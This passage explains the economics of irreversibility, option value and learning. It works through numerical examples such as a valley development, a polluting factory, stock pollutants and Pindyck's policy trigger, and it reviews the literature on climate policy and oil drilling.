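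Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, rejected Fisher's proof and split real option value into quasi-option value and what they call the pure postponement value, which is the value of waiting without news minus the value of investing now. In the valley, the postponement value is 1 − 3 = −2, so the real option value is 4 − 2 = 2. According to the 2015 finance paper, Fisher conceded in 2005 that the two option values are equal only in special cases.

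Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, thought Fisher had missed that the two values are not equivalent when an uninformed planner would invest at once. They also thought Mensink and Requate had left out the case in which she would wait even without new information. In that case the two values can be equal, provided the analyst also lets the uninformed planner invest later.

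Traeger's 2014 article gives a relation that covers all these cases, and he works through the details in an earlier version, *What's the Option?* (2013). He adds a third quantity, the *simple option value*. This is what a decision-maker who does not act now gains from being able to carry out the project next period instead of never, if no news arrives in between. In the valley it is 1, the expected gain from developing next period. If the net present value is positive and waiting is the better choice,

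real option value = quasi-option value + simple option value − net present value,

which for the valley is 4 + 1 − 3 = 2. The widget factory has a quasi-option value of 227 and a simple option value of 545, and subtracting its net present value of 600 gives 173, allowing for rounding.

The other cases need two adjustments. A negative net present value counts as zero, because a firm with a now-or-never choice would refuse the project. If the result is below zero, the real option value is zero, because the firm doesn't have to wait. The table applies these rules to the valley for different gains from developing this period.

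| Gain from developing this period | Net present value | Quasi-option value | Simple option value | Real option value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | Wait |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Wait |
| 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Develop |

Real option value can therefore be larger or smaller than quasi-option value, though the two are equal in one of Traeger's examples. A project costs 1 and pays either 2 or nothing, with equal probability. Without new information, its expected profit is zero whether the firm carries it out now or later. Any gain must therefore come from learning, and both measures equal the value of that learning.

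Either measure leads to the right decision if the analyst uses it properly. With real option value, she waits if it is positive and otherwise applies the usual net present value rule. With quasi-option value, she must first add the simple option value, and should act now only if the net present value is greater than the sum. Traeger considers using real option value more direct, and quasi-option value better at showing where the benefit of waiting comes from. For the widget factory, the sum is 773, of which 545 is what the firm could get by building a period later without any news. According to the 2015 finance paper, quasi-option value has only limited use in applied work.

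The OECD follows Traeger's distinction in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis and describes the use of "option value" for a related concept in finance as confusing.

### Evidence from oil drilling

Oil drilling is a good test of whether firms behave this way. A company cannot get back the money it spends on a well, it can often delay drilling, and its revenue depends on an oil price that changes daily. Traders also buy and sell options on oil futures, which are contracts to deliver oil at a later date. These options cost more when traders expect larger price swings, so researchers can infer from their prices how much volatility traders expect, which is called *implied volatility*.

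Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, combined data on oil drilling in Texas with this measure of expected volatility. He built a dynamic model of companies' choice between drilling now and drilling later, and found that their actual response to changes in volatility was similar in size to the best response under the theory. This is stronger evidence than a fall in drilling when prices become volatile, which could also happen because lenders become nervous or managers dislike risk. Those pressures may still have played a part, but they give no reason to expect a response of that size.

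Kellogg also found that a company would lose a significant amount by ignoring changes in volatility. The trigger model illustrates how such a loss arises. Suppose volatility rises from 20 to 40 per cent, but a firm keeps its old trigger of twice the cost. With interest and payout rates of 4 per cent, an opportunity to invest 100 in a project currently worth 100 is then worth about 39 to the firm, about 14 per cent less than the 45 it would be worth if the firm had raised its trigger to 3.73 times the cost.

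Third, he found that implied volatility explained companies' drilling better than measures calculated from past prices, which suggests that companies form their expectations by looking ahead, much as traders do.

In *Uncertainty and investment*, Dossani and Elder (2024) studied a later period, after horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing had spread through the American oil industry. They used weekly counts of US oil rigs since 2012 and measured uncertainty by implied volatility and by the returns on straddles, which are pairs of options that gain value when the price moves far in either direction. They found that greater uncertainty significantly reduced the number of rigs. Earlier studies had mostly used monthly data, which require stronger assumptions to separate the effect of uncertainty on drilling from other influences.

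Oil companies can infer the expected volatility of oil prices from the market every day. A firm planning the first product of its kind has no such market and must estimate volatility itself. In the trigger model, a firm that estimates volatility at 10 per cent should invest once the project's value reaches 1.42 times its cost, but at an estimate of 40 per cent it should wait until the value reaches 3.73 times the cost.

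## When the prospect of learning favours caution, and when it does not

In the valley and widget factory examples, the prospect of learning more was a reason to wait. Henry's irreversibility effect, stated as a general claim, is that people should take less of an irreversible action now if they expect to learn more later. The claim holds for the valley but fails for some other actions that do lasting harm.

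### A factory that can clean up

A factory owner has one chance, this year, to run a process that earns 3 but leaves waste in the soil. Next year the waste is equally likely to prove harmless or to do damage of 10, which she must pay for. She can remove the waste for 4 before any damage occurs.

If she expects to learn nothing before deciding on the clean-up, she will clean up in any case, because the cost of 4 is less than the expected damage of 5. Polluting is then worth 3 − 4 = −1, so she abstains. If a laboratory will instead tell her in time whether the waste is harmful, she will pay the 4 only if it is. Polluting is then worth 3 − ½ × 4 = 1, so the prospect of learning leads her to pollute.

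| Cost of clean-up | Polluting without news | Polluting with news | Best choice without news | Best choice with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Pollute | Pollute |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | Abstain | Pollute |
| 8 | −2 | −1 | Abstain | Abstain |
| Clean-up impossible | −2 | −2 | Abstain | Abstain |

The laboratory's report changes her decision only if cleaning up costs between 3 and 6. If nobody can remove the waste, her expected damage is 5 whatever the laboratory reports, and the result no longer holds.

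It also disappears if she can run the process next year instead. She would then wait for the report and pollute only if the waste is harmless, which is worth 1.5.

Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, give a rule that covers both the factory and the valley. An analyst who has compared the two possible first steps without allowing for learning should work out what the news is worth after each step, then adjust the comparison by the difference. For the factory owner, the news is worth 2 if she has polluted and nothing if she has abstained, so the adjustment favours polluting by 2. In the valley, the difference is the quasi-option value of 4, which favours preservation.

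### Epstein's condition

The economist Larry Epstein found a condition that settles the direction for many such problems. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, considers someone who chooses the size of a first action, x₁, then receives some news and revises her beliefs, and then makes a second choice, x₂, from whatever options x₁ has left her. Her beliefs are a list p of the probabilities of the possible states of the world, z₁, z₂ and so on. If U is her payoff, the value of having chosen x₁ when she comes to hold the beliefs p is

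J(x₁, p) = max over x₂ of Σ pᵢ U(x₁, x₂, zᵢ).

The effect of better information on the best first action, x₁, depends on how the marginal value of that action, ∂J/∂x₁, varies with the decision-maker's later beliefs, p. Better information lowers the best x₁ if ∂J/∂x₁ is concave in p and raises it if ∂J/∂x₁ is convex in p. If ∂J/∂x₁ is neither, better information can raise or lower the best x₁, depending on what the information is about.

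She can't predict which way the news will move her beliefs, because if she could, she should have moved them already. The average of her possible later beliefs therefore equals her present belief, and better information spreads them further apart. She picks the x₁ at which the marginal value, averaged over the possible news, is zero. If the marginal value is a concave function of her beliefs, spreading them out lowers this average below zero at the old x₁, so she chooses a smaller x₁. If the function is convex, the average rises and she chooses a larger one. Epstein calls information "better" if it leaves every possible user at least as well off, whatever the decision.

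Both examples fit the condition if the decision-maker can choose any share of the full project. In the valley, let m be the expected net benefit of development next period, given what the authority then believes. Developing now gains 2 this period. It does harm next period only if m is negative, because the authority would then have preferred to leave the land alone. The marginal value of developing now is therefore

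2 + min(m, 0),

which is concave. Without news m is 1 and the marginal value is 2. With news m is either 10 or −8, and the marginal value averages ½ × 2 + ½ × (−6) = −2, so the authority waits.

In the factory, let q be the probability that the waste is harmful. The owner will either pay 4 to clean up or accept an expected damage of 10q, whichever is less. The marginal value of polluting is

3 − min(4, 10q),

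which is convex because of the minus sign. Without news it is −1. With news q is either 0 or 1, and the average is ½ × 3 + ½ × (−1) = 1. If clean-up is impossible, the expression becomes 3 − 10q, a straight line, and spreading out her beliefs has no effect on the average.

### Why land is a special case

When the choice between building on land and preserving it is all-or-nothing, the prospect of learning more can only favour preserving it, because an authority that has already built cannot use new information. Epstein calls this result trivial to derive.

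He also proves a less obvious result, for a planner who can pave any share of a tract of farmland for highways but cannot turn it back into farms. Each extra hectare of farmland or highway brings a smaller benefit than the last, and the benefits in each period depend only on how much of each there is in that period. Paving today can therefore hurt her later only by removing farmland she would have liked to keep. The prospect of better information makes her pave less today, provided some findings would make her regret the paving and others would not. If a study could only show whether to pave a little more or a lot more, the prospect of it would not change how much she paves today.

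Mäler shows that the irreversibility effect no longer holds in every case if land can be restored at a constant cost per unit. In the valley example, suppose restoration costs 4, so the authority can never lose more than 4 by having built. If it expects development to bring nothing next period, and news will change this estimate to either 4 or −4, the expected loss from having built rises from 0 to 2, which is a reason to wait. Now suppose it expects development to bring −4, and news will change this estimate to either 0 or −8. The expected loss from having built falls from 4 to 2, because the authority will lose nothing in the better case and will restore the valley at a cost of 4 in the worse one. Here the news helps an authority that has built, because it can avoid a needless restoration.

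### Pollution that accumulates

Greenhouse gases do not fit Epstein's highway example, because gas emitted today stays in the air and makes later emissions more harmful. Some economists had nevertheless argued from the irreversibility effect that society should cut emissions further if it expects to learn more about the damage. Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's two conditions, so his theorem does not establish whether the prospect of learning justifies lower or higher emissions today.

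A small model shows how this happens. Society has already emitted 2 units of a gas and will emit b more next period. Emitting b units brings a benefit of 10b − b²/2, so the last unit adds 10 − b. The damage is x/2 times the square of the total stock, where x is unknown. If m is the expected value of x next period, the last unit does expected harm of m(2 + b). Society emits until the last unit's expected harm equals its benefit, or emits nothing if even the first unit would do more harm than good. An extra unit emitted today does the same harm as an extra unit emitted later.

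| Expected x next period | Later emissions | Harm from one more unit today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 6 | 0 | 12 |

If society expects x to be 1 and will learn nothing, one more unit emitted today does harm of 6. If it will learn whether x is 0 or 2, the expected harm is only ½ × 0 + ½ × 8 = 4, so it should emit more now, because it will cut its later emissions if x turns out to be 2.

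If society expects x to be 5, the result reverses. Without news, the harm from one more unit is 10. If society will learn whether x is 4 or 6, the expected harm is 10.8, so it should emit less now. When x is 6, society would like to take gas out of the air, but the most it can do is stop emitting. This is the irreversibility effect, and it appears only when the news might be bad enough that society would want negative emissions.

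In the working-paper version, Ulph and Ulph also adapted an empirical model of global warming. They found that, for most parameter values, society should cut current emissions by less if it may get better information about the damage than if it will not. A large cut may still be right in both cases.

Whether learning raises or lowers early emissions also depends on the shape of the benefit and damage curves. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, confirm that with quadratic curves, as in the small model, learning raises early emissions as long as later emissions stay above zero. With certain logarithmic curves it has no effect, and with certain square-root curves it lowers them. Salanié and Treich advise caution in choosing such curves for simulations, because the direction of the effect depends on precise properties that are not easy to determine.

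### Precaution and attitudes to risk

So far every decision-maker has cared only about the average result. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked whether economic theory supports the *precautionary principle* when people dislike risk. In the Rio Declaration, the principle means that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They take theory to support the principle if a society that expects science to progress should do at least as much prevention now as one that expects no progress.

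In their model, people consume a product that may turn out to be toxic. They consume c₁ now, and a fraction δ of it remains in their surroundings. Next period they consume c₂, which brings total exposure to C = δc₁ + c₂. Each unit of exposure then does damage x. If they also have a fixed income of W next period, they are left with

W + c₂ − xC = (W − δc₁) + (1 − x)C.

In the second period, people face the same choice as an investor with wealth K = W − δc₁ who decides how many units C to buy of an asset that returns 1 − x per unit.

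Suppose their well-being from an amount w is w¹⁻ᵞ/(1 − γ). The number γ is their *relative risk aversion*: when w rises by 1 per cent, the value of an extra unit of w falls by about γ per cent. An investor with this attitude to risk always stakes the same multiple of her wealth when her beliefs are the same. So C = kK, where k depends only on her beliefs p, and the value of the second period is

J = K¹⁻ᵞ g(p)/(1 − γ), where g(p) = E[(1 + k(1 − x))¹⁻ᵞ].

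More information can never make a single decision-maker worse off, so J is convex in p. If γ is below 1, then 1 − γ is positive and g must be convex too. If γ is above 1, then 1 − γ is negative and g must be concave. Differentiating J with respect to c₁ gives

∂J/∂c₁ = −δK⁻ᵞ g(p).

The minus sign reverses the curvature. When γ is below 1, the marginal value of consuming now is concave in beliefs, so by Epstein's theorem the prospect of learning reduces consumption. When γ is above 1, the marginal value is convex, and the prospect of learning increases consumption. When γ is 1, well-being is the logarithm of w and the marginal value is −δ/K, which does not depend on p, so the prospect of learning does not change consumption.

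Two opposing effects lie behind this result. Better information will make people better off on average next period, so they have less reason to limit consumption now. The strength of this effect depends on their *absolute risk aversion*, A = −v″/v′, where v is their well-being as a function of w. But they will also adjust their exposure to risk in response to what they learn, which makes next period's consumption more variable as seen from today. People prepare for a riskier future by consuming less now if they are *prudent*, and P = −v‴/v″ measures their prudence. Gollier and colleagues show that the second effect is stronger when P is greater than 2A. With constant relative risk aversion, A is γ/w and P is (γ + 1)/w, so the condition is γ + 1 > 2γ, which again means that γ is below 1.

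They prove that if the risk is small or the damage has only two possible levels, this comparison determines whether the prospect of learning favours caution. For larger and more complicated risks, it does so only within one family of utility functions, which includes those with constant relative risk aversion. Outside that family, the direction depends on the particular risk and news.

The cited estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, and economists need a value of about 30 to explain why shares have earned so much more than bonds. If γ is close to 30, the prospect of learning favours consuming more of the suspect product today. But these estimates come largely from how people treat their own money, and a government setting limits on a toxic substance need not share their attitude to risk.

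The derivation allows c₂ to be negative, as if people could remove the product from their surroundings. Gollier and colleagues also ran simulations in which c₂ cannot be negative. In these simulations, the damage has two equally likely levels, and a message about it shifts the odds to at most 70 to 30.

| Relative risk aversion | Effect of better information if people can remove the product | Effect if they cannot |
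|---|---|---|
| ½ | Consumption now falls from 10 to 4 | Falls from 10 to below 2 |
| 1 | No change | Falls once the message is informative enough |
| 2 | Consumption now rises | Falls over one range and rises over another |

Irreversibility favours caution here, but at a risk aversion of 2 the effect of being better off later works against it. Gollier and colleagues also note that many climate models use logarithmic well-being and have no irreversibility constraint, which may be why people using them found that learning hardly matters.

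Epstein had already found the same dividing line for a saver. Money she spends now is gone for good, so the irreversibility effect suggests she should save more if she will soon learn what return her savings will earn. She does if her relative risk aversion is below 1, but if it is above 1 she spends more now, because she expects to manage the remaining money better.

### How general the irreversibility effect is

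Epstein's condition is hard to apply because J already contains the solution to the second decision. Later economists looked for conditions on the payoffs themselves. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2007) addresses necessary and sufficient conditions for problems in which the benefits of one period depend on actions in another, as with accumulating pollution.

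Salanié and Treich characterise all the payoff functions for which the prospect of learning always shifts the first action in the same direction. The class includes every problem in which the payoff is proportional to the unknown quantity, or to that quantity plus a constant, so that only its expected value matters for the second choice. The stock-pollution model belongs to this class as long as later emissions stay above zero. Most payoff functions lie outside it, and for those some news favours more of the first action and other news favours less, so Salanié and Treich conclude that the effect of learning is usually ambiguous.

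Even Arrow and Fisher's result depends on assuming that further development costs nothing extra and that restoration is impossible. Salanié and Treich replace these assumptions with a cost that rises smoothly as the decision-maker departs from the first choice in either direction. The effect of learning then depends on how quickly that cost steepens, which an economist would rarely know.

They also interpret this in terms of mistakes. Learning favours the first step that makes later mistakes more costly, because someone who expects to be well informed will make fewer of them. An authority that has preserved the valley can still make an expensive mistake next period, by building in the bad case or failing to build in the good one. If it has already built, it has no decision left to get wrong. For the factory owner, polluting is the step that leaves room for error. She may spend 4 on removing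 harmless waste, or save 4 and suffer damage of 10. Economists had often described learning as favouring flexible choices. The factory owner's case fits that description only if polluting counts as the flexible choice, since it is the one that leaves her a decision to make.

The prospect of learning also makes some irreversible investments more attractive, because they let a firm profit more from good news. Epstein considers a firm that buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers after it has learned more. Suppose the price will be 1 or 3 with equal chance, and output rises with the square root of the number of workers. The firm's best profit, before the cost of the machines, is then proportional to the square of the price it expects when it hires. Without news, the firm expects a price of 2, whose square is 4. If it learns the price before hiring, the square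 averages ½ × 1 + ½ × 9 = 5. The prospect of news therefore raises the value of an additional machine by a quarter, so the firm should buy more machines now, even though it cannot return them.

### A test for particular cases

The prospect of learning favours caution when an early action removes later choices that better information could make one want, provided the action does not otherwise change the value of that information. Learning may favour acting if the action creates a later choice that abstaining would not, such as a clean-up. Where attitudes to risk matter, or where today's action changes the harm done by later ones, these conditions are not enough to decide, and an analyst has to calculate the value of the information after each possible first step.

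Fisher and Hanemann's 1986 paper deals with lakes polluted by nutrients from sewage. The nutrients feed algae, and the trout decline. The trout may recover after many years if the discharges stop early enough, but if the discharges stop later, another species may have taken the trout's place, and the trout may never return even when the water is clean.

Suppose a town could treat its sewage now, or go on discharging it into a lake for five years while biologists survey how much people value the trout. If five more years of discharge would destroy the trout for good, the town would lose the option of saving them, which it will want if the survey shows that people value them highly. The prospect of the survey then favours treatment now, even though the money spent on a treatment plant can't be recovered either. If the lake would recover anyway, the town can wait without losing any option it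 might later want, and it may learn from the survey that it doesn't need the plant. If the trout have already gone for good, no finding about their value can strengthen the case for treatment.

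## Competing irreversibilities: when both acting and waiting close doors

The town with the polluted lake could lose the money for a treatment plant if it acted, or the trout if it waited. In the valley, the lasting harm came from building, so the authority could avoid it by doing nothing. Fisher and Hanemann call the lake case a sin of omission because the lasting harm there comes from failing to act.

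Climate change is the most studied problem of this kind. No policy keeps every option open, because reducing emissions requires equipment whose owners can rarely get their money back, and continued emissions add carbon dioxide to the air, where much of it stays for centuries.

### A harm that waiting partly locks in

Suppose an authority can install equipment now at a sunk cost of 4. The equipment prevents a harm that will be either 10 or 0, with equal probability. If the authority waits one period, it learns which, but by then a share s of any harm is unavoidable. The equipment still costs 4 but prevents only the rest.

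Acting now costs 4 whatever happens. Never acting costs 5 in expected harm, so the usual rule favours acting. An authority that waits pays nothing if the harm turns out to be 0. If the harm turns out to be 10, it suffers 10s and pays 4 to prevent the remainder. Its expected cost is

½ × 0 + ½ × (4 + 10s) = 2 + 5s,

which is below 4 only if s is below 0.4.

| Share locked in | Acting now | Waiting without news | Waiting for news | Better choice |
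|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | Wait |
| 0.2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | Wait |
| 0.4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | Either |
| 0.6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Act now |
| 0.8 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Act now |

Once the share reaches 0.6, the news is worthless, because the equipment could then prevent at most 4 of harm at a cost of 4. Even after the worst finding, the authority would gain nothing by buying the equipment.

Each choice carries its own possible regret. If the authority acts now, it has an even chance of wasting 4, an expected waste of 2. If it waits, it has an even chance of suffering a locked-in harm of 10s, an expected loss of 5s. For a cost C and a harm H that occurs with probability p, waiting is better when

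p × sH < (1 − p) × C,

provided the harm that remains is still worth preventing.

### Emissions and equipment in the same model

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied both irreversibilities in a model with learning. A society that expects to learn more about the damage may want to emit less now in case the pollution proves very harmful, but it may also want to buy less abatement equipment now in case the pollution proves harmless. Fisher (2000), in *Reflections on Irreversibility*, explains that either effect can change first-period emissions if society learns enough, and that they work in opposite directions. Which effect is stronger depends on how fast the pollutant decays, how fast the equipment wears out and how much damage society expects.

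Both irreversibilities are lower limits, since neither emissions nor equipment purchases can be negative. As in the small model of accumulating pollution, a limit matters only if new information could make society want to go below it.

Suppose society had planned to emit 10 units next period and learns that it has already emitted 3 too many. It can make up for the excess by emitting 7 instead, and it could do the same for any excess up to 10. Now suppose it has 6 units too many of equipment, of which 2 will wear out over the period. Even if it buys nothing, it will still have 4 excess units at the end of the period.

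In a second paper from 1996, Kolstad added learning to DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. Fisher reports that sunk equipment had a significant effect on early investment, but irreversible emissions did not. In Kolstad's scenarios, society would never want negative emissions later to make up for emitting too much today. Fisher considers this consistent with Ulph and Ulph's main result that the prospect of learning lowers early emissions if the inability to make emissions negative would constrain society even without learning.

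Kolstad's result concerns only how the prospect of learning should change today's policy. Every ton of carbon dioxide still does more harm because it persists, and a planner should count that harm whether or not she expects to learn anything.

Fisher thought economic models understated how long carbon dioxide stays in the air. The widely used version of DICE modelled its decay with a single equation, which returned the concentration to its pre-industrial level within a thousand years. In reality, the air mixes with the surface of the ocean over a few decades, but further removal depends on the much slower mixing of surface water with the deep ocean. Fisher cites a calculation from 1997 in which the concentration was still nearly three times the pre-industrial level after a thousand years. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming* (Narain and Fisher, 1999) cites an estimate from 1987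 that 13 to 18 per cent of emitted carbon dioxide stays in the air for several thousand years. Nordhaus later replaced the single equation with three.

The correction makes a large difference only at a low discount rate. A harm of 100 a century from now counts as 2 today at a rate of 4 per cent, and as 37 at 1 per cent.

### A trigger for environmental policy

In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) used the trigger method from investment theory to ask when a government should adopt a permanent policy. The policy has a sunk cost, which is a reason to wait, but it also has what he calls a sunk benefit, because it prevents damage that nobody could undo later.

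In his basic model, each ton of pollutant in the environment causes θ dollars of harm a year. This harm fluctuates randomly, in the same way as the project's value in the investment model. The pollutant decays at a rate λ a year. The government can end all emissions permanently at a sunk cost of k for each ton of yearly emissions.

Suppose θ is as likely to rise as to fall, so that its expected value stays the same. A ton emitted today then does harm with a present value of θ/(r + λ), and preventing one ton a year for ever is worth θ/[r(r + λ)]. Under the usual rule, the government adopts the policy when this exceeds k. The trigger under uncertainty is higher:

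θ\* = k × r(r + λ) × b/(b − 1),

where b is the root above 1 of ½σ²b(b − 1) = r, the equation from the investment model for a value with no average growth.

In Pindyck's example, the interest rate is 4 per cent, the decay rate is 2 per cent and volatility is 20 per cent. Ending emissions of 300,000 tons a year costs $2 billion. Under the usual rule, the government should act once the harm reaches $16 per ton, but counting the value of waiting raises that threshold to $32. If the harm is $20, adopting the policy now brings a net gain of $0.5 billion. The option to adopt it later is worth $0.78 billion, so the government should wait.

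The table applies his formula to a pollutant that decays and to one that never does.

| Volatility of the harm | Trigger with 2% decay a year | Trigger with no decay |
|---|---|---|
| None (usual rule) | $16.0 | $10.7 |
| 20% | $32.0 | $21.3 |
| 40% | $59.7 | $39.8 |

Action against a pollutant that never decays is justified at two-thirds of the harm per ton required for one that decays. But volatility of 20 per cent doubles the threshold for both pollutants, so persistence does not cancel the effect of uncertainty. Pindyck explains that adopting the policy commits society to the whole future path of reductions, while a short delay adds only the emissions from that period.

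He also looked at a version in which the harm depends on the square of the stock and the stock fluctuates. With no decay, the government should act when the stock reaches 5.5 million tons if a typical yearly fluctuation is 0.3 million tons, and 16.2 million tons if it is 4 million. With decay of 2 per cent, those thresholds rise to 11.1 and 25.8 million tons.

The result also held when Pindyck let the government reduce emissions in small permanent steps instead of all at once. He ran 10,000 simulations for each level of volatility. Without uncertainty, the government initially cut emissions from 300,000 to about 70,000 tons a year. With greater uncertainty, it allowed more emissions at the start because each small cut was also a permanent commitment.

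Uncertainty is a reason for delay here because the policy has a sunk cost. Pindyck describes a 1992 model by Jon Conrad in which only the pollution is irreversible, and more volatile damage lowers the level of harm at which society should stop emitting. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, found no simple irreversibility effect when uncertainty is small, because the persistence of the pollutant counteracts the sunk cost of reducing it.

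Pindyck concedes that treating the whole cost as sunk may be extreme, although he thinks lasting commitments are typical of environmental laws such as the US Clean Air Act. His model may also understate the risk of waiting. In the model, the harm per ton moves gradually and the government always knows its current level, so it can watch the harm rise from $20 to $32 and act at once, without ever finding that it has already passed a point of no return.

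### When delay makes the harm more likely

In the locked-in example, the chance of harm is one half whenever the authority acts. Suppose instead that another period of emissions raises that chance to 60 per cent. Waiting then has an expected cost of 0.6 × (4 + 10s), and it is better than acting now only if s is below about 0.27, compared with 0.4 before.

*Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility* (Fisher and Narain, 2003) includes this effect in a two-period model. Society divides a fixed income between consumption and abatement equipment, and can turn equipment back into consumption only at a cost. Before the second period, it learns whether a climate event, such as a 5°F rise in average global temperature, has occurred and whether the damage is high or low.

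They found that society should invest less in the first period if equipment is harder to convert, and more if greenhouse gases last longer. If the risk of damage grows with the stock of gas, society should invest more, regardless of how hard the equipment is to convert or how long the gas lasts. In their numerical results, the difficulty of converting equipment had a stronger effect than either the persistence of the gas or the dependence of risk on the stock.

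The ranking shows how strongly early investment responds to each feature, but it does not make delay the better policy. The best level of investment may be high even after a reduction for sunk equipment. Fisher, describing an earlier version of the work, reported that sunk equipment has an uncertain effect once the risk depends on the stock. Society has a reason to buy less equipment because it may not need it, but the equipment also makes the event less likely.

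The effect of a possible catastrophe on the case for abatement depends on whether people can influence its risk. *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital* (Narain and Fisher, 2000) models a catastrophe that reduces well-being to zero for ever. If its hazard rate, the chance per year that it happens given that it has not happened yet, is fixed, the planner adds this rate to her discount rate. At an interest rate of 4 per cent and a hazard rate of 1 per cent, she discounts future benefits at 5 per cent, which makes abatement less attractive. If the hazard rate rises with the stock of pollutant, however, abatement also makes the catastrophe less likely.

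This model has no learning and covers only the long run, after investment has settled at a constant level. Being unable to resell equipment then makes no difference, because society replaces what wears out and never wants to sell the rest. Pollution that lasts longer still calls for more investment. Narain and Fisher accept that the main question for greenhouse gases is how soon and how strictly to cut emissions, which their long-run result does not resolve.

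They also disagree with Kolstad about what makes equipment sunk. He measures it by how slowly the equipment wears out, while they measure it by how hard the equipment is to convert to another use. A firm may still be able to sell a machine that lasts for decades, so buying durable equipment need not be a lasting mistake.

### Points of no return and slow construction

Some damage becomes irreversible suddenly. In his 2000 talk, Fisher gave the example of the West Antarctic ice sheet, whose disintegration would raise sea levels by 5 to 6 metres.

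Suppose the harm, which will be either 10 or 0, becomes unavoidable in ten years, and the authority will learn in six years which it is. If the authority can install the equipment immediately, it can wait for the news, at an expected cost of 2. If construction takes five years, the authority has to start by the fifth year, before the news arrives. It should then build without knowing, since the equipment costs 4 and the expected harm is 5. Slow construction can therefore favour early abatement even when the harm is still years from becoming unavoidable.

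The authority may not know the deadline either. Let u be the chance that it will be too late to prevent any of the harm by the time the authority can respond. Waiting then costs

½ × [4(1 − u) + 10u] = 2 + 3u,

so it is better than acting now if u is below two-thirds. An authority may thus be right to wait even if it will probably be too late, because there is an even chance that it never needed the equipment. But if the possible harm is 20 instead of 10, waiting costs 2 + 8u, and the authority should act now if u is above one quarter.

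Even without uncertainty, a damage threshold can justify early action. Farzin (1996), in *Optimal Pricing of Environmental and Natural Resource Use with Stock Externalities*, found that abatement should begin immediately even if the pollutant does no damage at first. Pollution that is harmless today can bring the stock closer to the level at which damage begins.

### What decides the balance

The relative cost of undoing each choice matters more than whether either is strictly irreversible. In the locked-in example, suppose the authority could resell unneeded equipment for half its price. Acting now would cost 3 on average instead of 4, and waiting would be better only if s were below 0.2. If the authority could instead repair any harm later for half the cost of the harm, waiting would never cost more than ½ × 5 = 2.5, so it should wait however much of the harm locks in.

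For climate policy, such a repair would mean removing carbon dioxide from the air. *Optimal climate policy with negative emissions* adds this possibility to a version of DICE and finds that emissions can then fall more gradually. The best policy relies heavily on removal and still meets the Paris Agreement's target of limiting warming to between 1.5 and 2°C. A society that cuts emissions more slowly because it expects to remove carbon dioxide later is betting that removal will work at the modeled scale and cost.

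Some irreversible losses matter less because people can find a substitute. Fisher considers the objection that a country which refuses to dam a canyon must burn coal or oil for its electricity, which is also irreversible. He replies that other deposits and energy sources can replace the fuel, while people who value the Grand Canyon may accept no replacement.

Whether to wait for research depends on how quickly it will produce an answer relative to how quickly harm becomes unavoidable. If 5 per cent of the original harm locks in each year, the authority in the example should wait only if the answer will arrive within eight years. At 2 per cent a year, the limit is twenty years. A ten-year research programme would therefore be worth waiting for at the 2 per cent rate but not at 5 per cent.

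The uncertainty may also never be resolved. Pindyck saw little evidence in 1998 that uncertainty about the social costs of global warming, acid rain or species extinction was ending. He thought people's assessment of these costs instead kept changing. His model still favours waiting because each change is informative, but a policymaker who expects one decisive study may wait too long.

The worst outcomes of the two choices can also differ greatly. A needless purchase wastes at most the price of the equipment, while the harm from waiting may be many times larger. If the possible harm in the example rises from 10 to 20 and its probability stays at one half, the critical share falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

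Waiting can still be better when a disaster is rare but severe. Suppose the harm is 40 with a probability of one eighth, which leaves the average harm at 5. Waiting now costs 0.5 + 5s, so it is better as long as s is below 0.7. The disaster is worse than before, but the authority is also much more likely to find that it never needed the equipment.

This comparison assumes that the authority cares only about averages. Suppose it has resources of 50, and that 60 per cent of any harm will lock in. Waiting costs 3.5 on average, less than the 4 for acting now. But if the disaster occurs, the authority will lose 28 and have only 22 left. If its well-being is the logarithm of what it has left, it values waiting as much as a certain 45.1. Acting now leaves it with 46, so it should act now.

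Several climate models now include such attitudes to risk. Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2013), in *The Social Cost of Stochastic and Irreversible Climate Change*, added possible tipping events to the 2007 version of DICE and found that carbon taxes should be much higher than models without uncertainty imply. Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner (2023), in *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset*, priced carbon with methods from finance and found economic support for the Paris targets. These results favour strong early action, but they do not show that the prospect of learning is the reason. To test this, a modeller would have to hold the risks fixed and compare a society that expects to learn more with one that does not.

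## When one learns only by acting

In most of the examples so far, information arrived over time, whatever the decision-maker did. Economists call this *passive learning*. *Active learning* comes only from taking the action, or part of it. An oil company can learn next year's oil price by waiting, but it may have to drill to find out whether there is any oil. The company may also learn from others, because if a neighbour strikes oil, there is more likely to be oil under the company's land too.

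The advice to wait depends on passive learning. Suppose an authority that leaves the valley alone will learn nothing, but that developing a tenth of it will reveal which of the two outcomes it faces. The trial gains 0.2 this period. In the good case the authority then develops the rest and gains 10, and in the bad case it stops with a loss of 0.8. The trial is therefore worth

0.2 + ½ × 10 − ½ × 0.8 = 4.8,

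compared with 3 for developing everything now and 1 for waiting. Even if the trial cost the authority 1 this period instead of gaining 0.2, it would be worth 3.6 and still be the best choice.

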